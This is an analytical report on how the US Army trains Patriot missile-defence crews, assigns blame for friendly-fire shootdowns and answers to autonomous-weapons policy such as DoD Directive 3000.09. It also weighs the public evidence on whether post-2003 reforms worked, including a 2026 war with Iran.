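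Career paths give the Navy another advantage. Officers normally serve at sea before they train as department heads, and a captain has around 20 years of experience. A Patriot lieutenant, by contrast, may take charge of the control station in a first assignment. But seniority can also make backup harder, because a junior sailor who doubts a captain's decision has to challenge someone with far more rank and experience, often in seconds. Captains' tours are also short. The Washington Times describes two years as standard.

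A ship's crew also lives and works together for months at sea, which should give it an advantage over a Patriot crew whose members arrive and leave at different times. This did not help the Gettysburg enough, because much of the information its crew needed was on the carrier and in the returning aircraft. A Patriot crew similarly depends on its battalion and on the pilots who fly through its sector, and keeping the same three soldiers together would not give them practice working with either.

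## What weapons policy requires of training and who answers when it fails

The US Army and Navy design their own operator training, but both must follow a Pentagon policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The policy requires them to train operators and to certify that they have done so. It does not specify how many hours of training operators need, what score they must reach or how many of the machine's errors they should catch. International texts are no more exact. This matters most after an accident, because without a standard it is hard to tell whether the operator or the training was inadequate.

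### The Pentagon's directive

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order that binds the armed services but is not a law. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, analyses the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update. The training clauses may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

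The 2023 version divides responsibility for training among several officials:

- The civilian secretaries of the services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The secretaries must also review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.
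- The under secretary for personnel sets policy for training individuals and units.
- Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region, must use each system in a way that fits its operators' training.

A secretary can meet the first duty by certifying that operators have been trained, without showing that they can catch an error, so a certified crew may still not be qualified in Hawley and Mares's sense. The second duty is more demanding. If the directive had existed in 2003, the Army could probably have met the first duty but not the second, because Patriot training left out a known misclassification fault.

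The directive does not name Patriot, but its definitions appear to cover both of the system's modes. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. Patriot's automatic mode fits this definition. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is semi-autonomous because a person still decides which targets to engage. The training duties above apply to both kinds of weapon.

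However, the directive's strictest check on training probably does not apply to Patriot. Before the services field a new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its training, displays and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or mass attacks, provided that they target equipment. The exemption easily covers an Aegis ship defending itself or a Patriot battery guarding an air base, but it is less clear whether it covers a battery protecting a city or an army on the move. Patriot also entered service 28 years before the first version of the directive, so the review could now apply only to modifications.

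The exemption makes sense for fielding missile defences quickly, but it means nobody outside the service has to check whether the training works. The dispute over definitions therefore has practical consequences. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, traces a gap in Pentagon policy to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

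Hawley has seen a similar requirement achieve little. For about 20 years before his 2017 paper, he writes, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and commanders confidently said they met the requirement, even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. The statute he cites concerns strategic defences that attack ballistic missiles soon after launch, which Patriot does not do, so it is doubtful how far the statute applied to Patriot. But a service could treat "appropriate levels of human judgment" the same way, because it can define what is appropriate for its own system.

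### Commitments beyond the Pentagon

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The Pentagon's directive has more force but does not mention automation bias. However, the declaration sets no test of whether training has reduced the bias.

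Whether the declaration covers Patriot depends on what counts as AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in an April 2026 report that Patriot and Aegis rely on fixed if-then rules, not machine learning. The declaration defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Classifying a track arguably qualifies, but a government could read the definition more narrowly and exclude its older air defences.

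Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted principles for military AI in 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into internal requirements. Britain does not operate Patriot, but the same doubt about rule-based software would apply to its own air defences. The principle on understanding is partly a design requirement, because the system itself must include ways to make it understandable, and it sets no pass mark for operators.

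The UN talks in Geneva have gone less far. In 2023 the group of government experts on autonomous weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, provide "appropriate training and instructions for human operators". This wording is not binding and sets no measurable standard. The group then received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, which left open whether that agreement would be binding. If autonomous weapons are defined as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, the definition could include Patriot's automatic mode, but probably not its semi-automatic mode.

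### The recommended reprimand

None of these texts existed when the Army had to assign blame for the F/A-18 shootdown of April 2003. By Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director ordered launchers to ready status without intending to fire, and the system launched automatically. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal letter that can end a career without a trial. It concluded that there was enough evidence at the time to stop the missile after launch, and faulted the director for not doing so.

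Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee once its outcome is known. The board knew that the missile had hit a Navy jet, but Hawley doubts that even the launch crew knew for certain what they had fired at. He argues that the crews in both shootdowns acted as the Army had trained them to, in a command climate that encouraged trust in the system.

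It is hard to judge between them, because the board's report is classified and Hawley does not describe what was on the director's screen. The Army could have tested the charge by giving other tactical directors the same information, without telling them the outcome, and counting how many stopped the missile. If most did, the director performed unusually poorly; otherwise, a reprimand would have punished one person for a weakness the whole force shared. Without working data recorders, the Army would have had to reconstruct the information the director had.

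Hawley's defence fits some of the director's actions better than others. Training explains why the director believed the missile label. It explains the order to ready the launchers only if the Army had failed to teach the director what that order would do in automatic mode. If the director had learned this and forgotten it under pressure, the lapse was partly the director's own, though understandable.

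The board condemned the training standard as too limited for so lethal a weapon, but wanted to reprimand the director, who had been trained to that standard. Both conclusions can be right only if the director fell short of even the limited standard. Hawley disputed the reprimand without rejecting the rest of the inquiry. When the officer who had led the inquiry asked for his opinion, Hawley replied that human factors research supported its conclusions and recommendations.

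### Operator, commander or institution

The case for holding operators responsible is that they have the last chance to prevent a wrong shot. The Pentagon's directive requires anyone who operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. That requirement would mean little if operators never had to answer for their decisions. Alpha Battery's reported decision to hold fire also suggests operators sometimes had a better choice.

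But operators can be only as careful as their knowledge, information and time allow. Soldiers who expect a reprimand also have a reason to keep quiet about near misses, which the Army needs to hear about to improve its training. The threat of punishment may not even make operators more careful, as Mosier and colleagues' experiment with pilots suggested.

The commander who certifies a crew is responsible in a different way, because commanders can see a crew's weaknesses over months, refuse a certificate and decide who goes on duty. A commander who certifies a crew that failed to meet the published standard, or who ignores a known weakness, should answer for it. The case for holding the commander responsible is much weaker when the crew met the standard, because a battalion commander cannot add a year to a course, correct the software or stop the Army from moving experienced soldiers elsewhere.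 The directive partly reflects this by giving the service secretaries the duty to certify.

The Army as an institution had the most power to prevent the 2003 shootdowns. It knew about the misclassification fault, set the training standard and decided how much experience a crew needed. Hawley describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will eventually produce through unexpected interactions. If he is right, replacing the tactical director would have done little to prevent another.

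Hawley's other evidence counts against using this reasoning to excuse the institution as well, on the grounds that failure was inevitable. He points to organisations that stay highly reliable in unpredictable conditions, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. They maintain what he calls "intelligent wariness", constant attention to small errors that could grow into disasters. He judged that Patriot units were not among them in 2003 or in 2017. The Army could have tried to run the units more like these organisations, though Hawley warns that this is difficult.

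On the public evidence, the Army deserves most of the blame for the training failures of 2003. Central Command also reported procedural violations, so this does not clear everyone in the chain of command. Blaming an institution can mean that nobody has to change anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to concerns that include accountability. The directive names officials who must certify and review training, but it sets no consequence for certifying a crew that turns out to be unprepared.

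### Is a poorly trained crew the same as no crew?

Hawley claims that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. If true, this would increase the institution's responsibility further. A crew improves on the software's judgement only if it holds fire more often when a label is wrong than when it is right. The claim is therefore close to the truth for a crew that accepts every label, or for one that holds fire on 5% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones, which only adds random refusals.

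A system with a poorly trained crew does not always behave like a fully automatic one. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire if a confused crew does nothing, whereas a fully automatic system would. A poorly trained crew can also make the system perform worse than full automation by entering the wrong settings. If the reports are right, Alpha Battery's officers did something the software could not do.

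Even so, the claim exposes a weakness in the directive, which counts a weapon as operator-supervised if it is designed to let operators intervene before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery keeps this classification, and the exemption that goes with it, even if its crew cannot recognise a mistake. The exemption therefore relies on good training, but it also means that senior officials do not have to examine that training.

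### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Recent American proposals mostly concern certifying the machine. LawAI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI systems to pass tests of robustness, human oversight and other qualities before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its known failures and the situations in which it should not be used. The document would give trainers an official list of errors to teach, which they have often lacked, but it would not certify operators.

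The group also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars come to understand a situation, and accepts that five seconds is a minimum. The rule would do little for Patriot, because the group would exempt urgent defensive systems and, by the British inquiry's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had more than five seconds. A pause might have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown, but only if the director had realised that a launch was coming. Patriot's adjustable review period already allowed a pause of more than five seconds in 1987.

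Congress has considered broader rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require systems that let operators supervise and intervene, records of how those systems selected targets, and reports of failures and near misses to a central repository. It would also make the Pentagon assess how using AI affects whether soldiers keep essential skills. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and as of summer 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

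The draft's most useful provisions for training are the records and near-miss reports. Investigators could use them to establish what a crew could have known, and trainers could build exercises from real errors. The draft is weaker on what operators must be able to do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not spell out what human judgement would look like. Liang also notes that the Pentagon office that would check the systems' performance faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

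### When training becomes an excuse

A duty to train operators can make it easier to blame them for a badly designed machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A service that teaches crews about a software fault instead of fixing it can say after an accident that the crew had been warned. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittle and opaque AI is a design problem, which training cannot correct once the system is in use.

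The Pentagon's directive offers some protection against this because it also places duties on designers. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. If an order to ready launchers can cause a launch without a clear warning, the system would be hard to justify under that rule, however well the Army had trained the tactical director.

Crews still need to learn about faults that engineers have not yet corrected. To keep this training from becoming an excuse for leaving faults uncorrected, the Army could assign each known fault to a named official, who must either have it corrected by a set date or accept the risk in writing. After an accident, investigators could then ask that official why the fault was still there and the crew why they missed it.

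## Whether the reforms worked: the public evidence

The US Army changed some of its Patriot training after the 2003 shootdowns and left much of it alone. It is hard to tell whether the changes worked, because crews rarely fire in combat and the fullest investigations of the shootdowns are classified. The public evidence comes from software tests, studies of soldiers and the record of later wars.

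### What the Army changed

Hawley gave this picture of the reforms in 2017:

| Area | Situation in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Attitude to the software | The Army accepted that the system is not always right |
| Firing decisions | The Army had added oversight to the chain of command |
| Scenarios | Training included incidents like those of 2003 |
| Track labels | Trainees learned how to query the system to confirm or disprove a label |
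| Training time | No substantial increase, either in the schools or in units |
| Teaching methods | Mostly additions to older courses, with the recommended new approaches not in use |
| Personnel practices | Operators still left air battle jobs before they became truly proficient |

He thought the acceptance that the software can be wrong, a reversal of the Army's pre-war position, was perhaps the most important change.

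Most of the training changes fit into the existing calendar. A trainer can add a mislabelled aircraft to a 45-minute simulated battle without lengthening the course. Keeping a lieutenant at the console for another year is much harder to arrange. If a course stays the same length, though, every new lesson takes time from existing ones.

Soldiers seem to have learned not to trust automation too much. The Patriot soldiers interviewed for the Army's 2019 study ranked automation bias seventh of eight problems, and most of those who tried the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer put a suspicious missile track on hold. But in both studies, researchers asked the soldiers to stop and think. The Army's software tests come closer to showing what crews do without prompting.

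### The PDB-6 test

The first major test after the war covered Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), Patriot software that the Army developed to fix many of the faults exposed in Iraq. A unit had to learn the software and then use it in a trial called a Limited User Test. Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the trial.

In the same trial, the Army tested a new way of controlling fire by adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post. Hawley compared it in 2007 to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, the new centre would take over decisions about when to shoot from the battery cabin and battalion control centre. Hawley took this as an implicit admission that leaving engagements to "two people inside a van" was no longer workable. The centre would have to give commanders a more accurate picture of the air, quickly enough for a ballistic missile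 engagement.

The unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. It completed its training events, but soldiers and crews missed their performance goals, which Hawley and Mares described as a warning sign to knowledgeable observers. Hawley's 2007 review of the episode found that trainers concentrated on getting through the events and paid too little attention to what the soldiers could do afterwards. They also did not focus enough on the air battle, the unit's main task in the test. The review found the standards, teaching methods and feedback after exercises inadequate as well. Hawley's team had described many of these problems in its 2006 report on training.

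Friendly fire then happened again in the test itself, along with the conditions that lead to it, such as disappearing tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley writes that all of these were "still all-too-frequent", and that many of the human problems of 2003 had returned with similar results.

This is good evidence that new software and a new command arrangement were not enough to solve the problem. It is weaker evidence about the training reforms, because most of them were still at the planning stage. The unit was also learning unfamiliar software and a new way of commanding at the same time, which would cause almost any crew to make more mistakes than usual. Hawley worried that poorly prepared soldiers would invalidate the test as a measure of the software and the new centre.

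"All-too-frequent" also doesn't give a rate. Test designers can put more faults and friendly aircraft into one afternoon than a battery would see in months on duty, so the number of errors in a test can't be compared directly with the number in a war.

The Army Evaluation Center's separate assessment of the system supports Hawley's conclusion. According to his review, the center found that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard required. Software that corrects old faults can also give operators more to understand, so training could improve and still fall further short of what the job requires.

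The request to release PDB-6 to units nevertheless contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly left out the human problems. If he is right, the test had revealed a training problem that the Army did not treat as a reason to hold back the software.

### How a test can miss a weak crew

Near the end of the PDB-6 test, the official who represented Patriot's users in its development asked Hawley's team how the Army had missed these problems after more than 20 years of human factors work on Patriot. The team went back through the assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s onwards.

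The early assessments dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied on questionnaires and interviews. That was reasonable for a system that people largely operated by hand. As Patriot became more automated, the operators' work changed, but the assessments stayed much the same. Some of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results, but by Hawley's account the Army's human factors specialists did not warn about them.

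When somebody did notice a human problem, it was usually called an isolated training issue that the schools or units could fix later. Hawley writes that most of these issues were never addressed. Developers had also assumed that operators would make up for the software's known trouble classifying tracks, but nobody had tested whether they could.

The Army's categories made this easier, because in test planning it classed soldiers' performance under "supportability" (roughly, whether the Army can staff and maintain a system) rather than as part of how well the system performs. In the PDB-6 test, Hawley's team found that testers mostly wanted to examine hardware and software and thought questionnaires would cover the operators. But operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", so they may rate something well because they have misunderstood it.

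The problem extended well beyond Patriot. Hawley cites reports from 1999 to 2003 in which the Defense Science Board and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the military for sending badly prepared soldiers into operational tests. The Board wrote in 2003 that the Army "continues to field new equipment without adequate training". The reports predate the Patriot reforms, so they can't show whether the reforms worked, but they do show that a test report without criticism of the crew is weak evidence that the crew was ready. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the testers counted the crew's mistakes or only asked the crew for its opinion.

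### Errors outside the script

In 2007 Hawley was fairly hopeful. He expected the Army to revise its school and unit training to put deliberate practice and active thinking ahead of crew drills. The Air Defense Artillery School had begun to make progress, and there had been a demonstration of new training methods for units, which he called a tentative first step.

Ten years later, he reported that the new approaches had not been put into practice. He also wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software, particularly when a test went "off-script" and operators met a situation they had not seen or trained for.

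This fits the objection that rehearsing a past error only teaches a crew one more rule. The Army had added the 2003 incidents to its scenarios, and according to Hawley, crews still struggled with problems they had not rehearsed. The new scenarios may still have helped. If errors were concentrated in unscripted events, crews may have been doing better with the scripted ones, some of which presumably resembled the 2003 incidents.

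However, the unscripted events might have been harder. Suppose crews catch 80% of the scripted errors and 40% of the unscripted ones. They may have memorised the answers, or the scripted errors may have been obvious, such as an aircraft classified as a missile despite flying at a third of a missile's speed, while the unscripted ones were subtle. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing crews on errors of similar difficulty, some rehearsed and some new.

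Hawley is also not a neutral judge of the reforms, since he recommended many of them and was measuring the Army against his own advice. He had unusually good access, though, and credited the Army for what it had changed. His 2017 statement deserves weight as an expert's observation, but it does not show how often the errors occurred or whether they had become less common since 2006.

### Two in eleven

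The 2003 combat record gives only a very rough estimate of how often Patriot crews would fire on friendly aircraft under the same conditions. Two of 11 engagements were friendly fire, a rate of 18%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 51.8%. General Vane considered the rate unacceptable, and it became the usual starting point for discussions of reform.

The limits are the underlying rates beyond which the result would be surprising. If the true rate were 2.3%, two or more friendly-fire cases in 11 engagements would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 51.8%, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with what happened, so the Army could have been unlucky with a system that hit a friend about once in 40 engagements, or lucky with one that did so about half the time.

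Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the engagements were independent. Both shootdowns happened within eleven days, with the same software, in the same crowded airspace.

For a later period without any friendly fire, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If the underlying rate is *p*, the chance of *n* engagements in a row without a friendly-fire case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

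*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After 30 engagements without friendly fire, one can be 95% confident that the friendly-fire rate is below about 10%, and after 100, below about 3%.

By this rule, about 17 clean engagements would be enough to reject a rate of 18%. But the 18% is itself uncertain, so showing that things had improved since 2003 takes more. Suppose that Patriot crews fought another 37 engagements with no friendly fire, for a total of 48. If the rate had never changed, the chance that both friendly-fire cases would fall among the first 11 is

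(11 × 10) ÷ (48 × 47) ≈ 4.9%

With 36 clean engagements, the figure would be just above 5%, so the Army would need 37 to meet the usual statistical standard. That result would show that the rate had fallen, but not why.

Either calculation requires a complete count of engagements, including the ones that went wrong. A tally of enemy targets destroyed isn't enough, because it leaves out any friendly aircraft hit. One Ukrainian unit's commander, for example, says it has destroyed nearly 250 targets. Using that number would give a limit of 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, however many friendly aircraft the unit had hit. The unit's crews also had different training.

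Friendly sorties may be a better thing to count than engagements. A battery that fires at 100 ballistic missiles will shoot down no friendly aircraft if they are all on the ground, however poor its crew's judgement. In 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. If nothing had changed since, a war with half as many sorties would produce one shootdown on average, and the chance of none would be about exp(−1), or 37%. A clean record in a war of that size would therefore be only slightly reassuring.

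### Other reasons for a better record

Suppose that a sound count did show less friendly fire. Training would be one of several possible explanations:

| Change | How it could reduce friendly fire without better crews |
|---|---|
| Tighter firing authority | A headquarters refuses a shot that the crew would have taken |
| New software | The crew sees fewer wrong labels |
| Better identification equipment | More friendly aircraft answer the electronic challenge |
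| Different airspace | Fewer friendly aircraft fly near the battery, or they keep to safer routes |

Firing authority is probably the most important of these, because it changed so much. The crew that shot down the Tornado could decide on its own to fire in self-defence, whereas in 2017, by Hawley's account, every Patriot shot still needed the Air Force's permission.

An invented example shows how this could hide a lack of progress. Suppose the system mislabels 100 friendly aircraft over several years and crews acting alone would fire at 20 of them. If a headquarters with a fuller picture of the air refuses 15 of the crews' requests to fire, the number of aircraft hit falls from 20 to five, even though the crews are no better than before. They would still be dangerous whenever they lost contact with headquarters, as the crew that shot down the Tornado nearly had.

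To find out whether training works, evaluators have to record what the crew planned to do before it heard from anyone else. Oversight is still valuable, because the pilots are equally safe whether headquarters or the crew prevents a shootdown.

Other changes may have made the job harder. PDB-6 was more demanding for operators, and the many drones in recent wars have given crews more objects to identify. Training could have become more effective even if the friendly-fire rate stayed the same or rose. Unless these effects can be separated, a good or bad record is weak evidence about training.

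### Patriot in the 2026 war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 put American Patriot crews under much heavier attack than in 2003. The most detailed favourable judgement of them comes from David Shank, a retired colonel who has commanded a Patriot battalion and headed the Air Defense Artillery School. About four weeks into the fighting, he told The War Zone in an interview that the soldiers and their systems were performing "extremely well" (*Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*, 2026). He admitted to being "a little biased", and he now runs a consultancy that works with defence contractors.

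Shank was not surprised that some missiles and drones got through, because Iran had so many. He also pointed out that crews deliberately let a missile land if it is heading for uninhabited desert. A success rate that counts those missiles is therefore misleading. Suppose Iran fires 100 missiles, 40 of which will miss everything of value, and crews fire at the other 60 and stop 54. They have stopped 54% of all the missiles but 90% of the ones they tried to stop.

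*Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), takes a more critical view of the same war. It lists Patriot and THAAD among the systems whose failures the war exposed, with the condition "if we trust the reporting". It criticises expensive equipment, not crews.

The two sides disagree about how well Patriot stops missiles, but settling that would not show whether crews have become better at recognising friendly aircraft. The 2003 crews had an excellent record against Iraqi missiles and still shot down friendly aircraft.

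The list of aircraft losses is more relevant. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, counts 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged since the war began. It attributes three of these to friendly fire, all of them over Kuwait on the same day, and none to an American Patriot crew.

That is encouraging after 2003, but the list covers only American aircraft, so an allied jet like the Tornado would not appear in it. It also leaves out near misses, which are the best warning of a coming shootdown. More than half of the entries are MQ-9 Reaper drones, at least 45 of which had been lost by August. The list does not give the cause of each loss, so a friendly battery could have hit one of them.

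The count is also still changing. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) describes the May version, which was about half as long, and notes that the researchers work from open sources and have no access to classified damage assessments. The Congressional Research Service warns that classification and questions of attribution may lead to revisions.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) covers the war up to the end of June, describing the mission and its resources, American losses, and diplomatic and economic activity. None of its main headings concerns the training of air defence crews. It puts the cost of the munitions used at $22.3 billion, which indicates the scale of the fighting, but that total covers weapons of every kind, so it can't be used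 to work out the number of Patriot engagements.

### Who shot down the F-15Es over Kuwait

The three aircraft lost to friendly fire were F-15E Strike Eagles, American fighter-bombers, and all six people aboard ejected and survived. The published evidence suggests that a fighter pilot shot them down, not a Patriot crew. If a Patriot crew had done so, this would have been the closest repeat of the 2003 shootdowns so far.

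CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, issued the first official account on 2 March. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. The phrase could mean a missile battery or a fighter on patrol. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and early rumours attributed the shots to a ground-based system.

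Three people familiar with the first reports soon gave The Wall Street Journal a different account, which Rogoway (2026) summarises in The War Zone. They said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Sources for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, though they may have seen the same initial reports.

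The wreckage fits this explanation. Rogoway notes that one F-15E spun to the ground with its tail fins missing and engines on fire, and that all three crews got out. He would expect a heavy surface-to-air missile to do more damage, although he does not rule one out. A small heat-seeking missile fired from behind would explain both the damage and the survivors, and might have given the crews no warning.

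By May, Air Force Times was reporting as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the three aircraft. In October, the Congressional Research Service still listed the losses only as friendly fire over Kuwait. The best-supported explanation is therefore that a fighter shot them down, but the official statements cited here do not confirm it.

On that evidence, the incident should not count for or against Patriot training. An F/A-18 pilot has different training and sensors from a Patriot crew, and a different view of the target. Adding the three aircraft to Patriot's record because the first statement mentioned "air defenses" would be a serious mistake, since it would more than double the number of friendly aircraft in that record.

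The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. The military had not released its full findings by 7 December. The Pentagon has decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so anyone counting such cases in future will have to search for both terms.

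These losses do show that people were misidentifying friendly aircraft in this war. If American Patriot crews watched the same busy skies and held their fire, their clean record would be stronger evidence than a clean record in empty skies. Judging that record would still require knowing how many friendly aircraft came within their range, how many of those the system mislabelled, and who stopped each shot.

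### Figures that would help

Some of the missing information already exists. Shank said that the Army was tracking how many interceptors its crews launched, how many hit and what damage resulted, and that it investigates when a missile gets through. The same reviews could examine every case in which the system called a friendly aircraft hostile, including those in which nobody fired. Four figures for each war would be especially useful:

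- the number of engagements, counted whether or not they succeeded
- the number of friendly aircraft that the system mislabelled within range of a battery
- the crew's intended action in each of those cases, before headquarters intervened
- the number of shots that headquarters refused

The older record is incomplete too, because the Army board's report and the full Defense Science Board study remain classified. By contrast, The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reproduces a summary that the Navy published within a year of the USS Gettysburg shootdown.

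The Army could learn more without waiting for a war by giving some crews a labelling error they have rehearsed and others a new error that experts consider equally difficult. If crews caught 80% of the rehearsed errors and 40% of the new ones, two groups of 23 crews would give the Army roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six crews to a battalion, those 46 crews would come from about eight battalions. Evaluations before deployment already bring whole battalions together in simulated battles.

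The Army would have a good reason not to publish everything. An enemy who knew which errors crews tend to miss could try to cause them, for example by making a missile behave like a returning aircraft. But the Army could publish the share of errors that crews caught each year without describing the errors. It could also show the details to auditors with security clearance, who could tell Congress whether crews were getting better.
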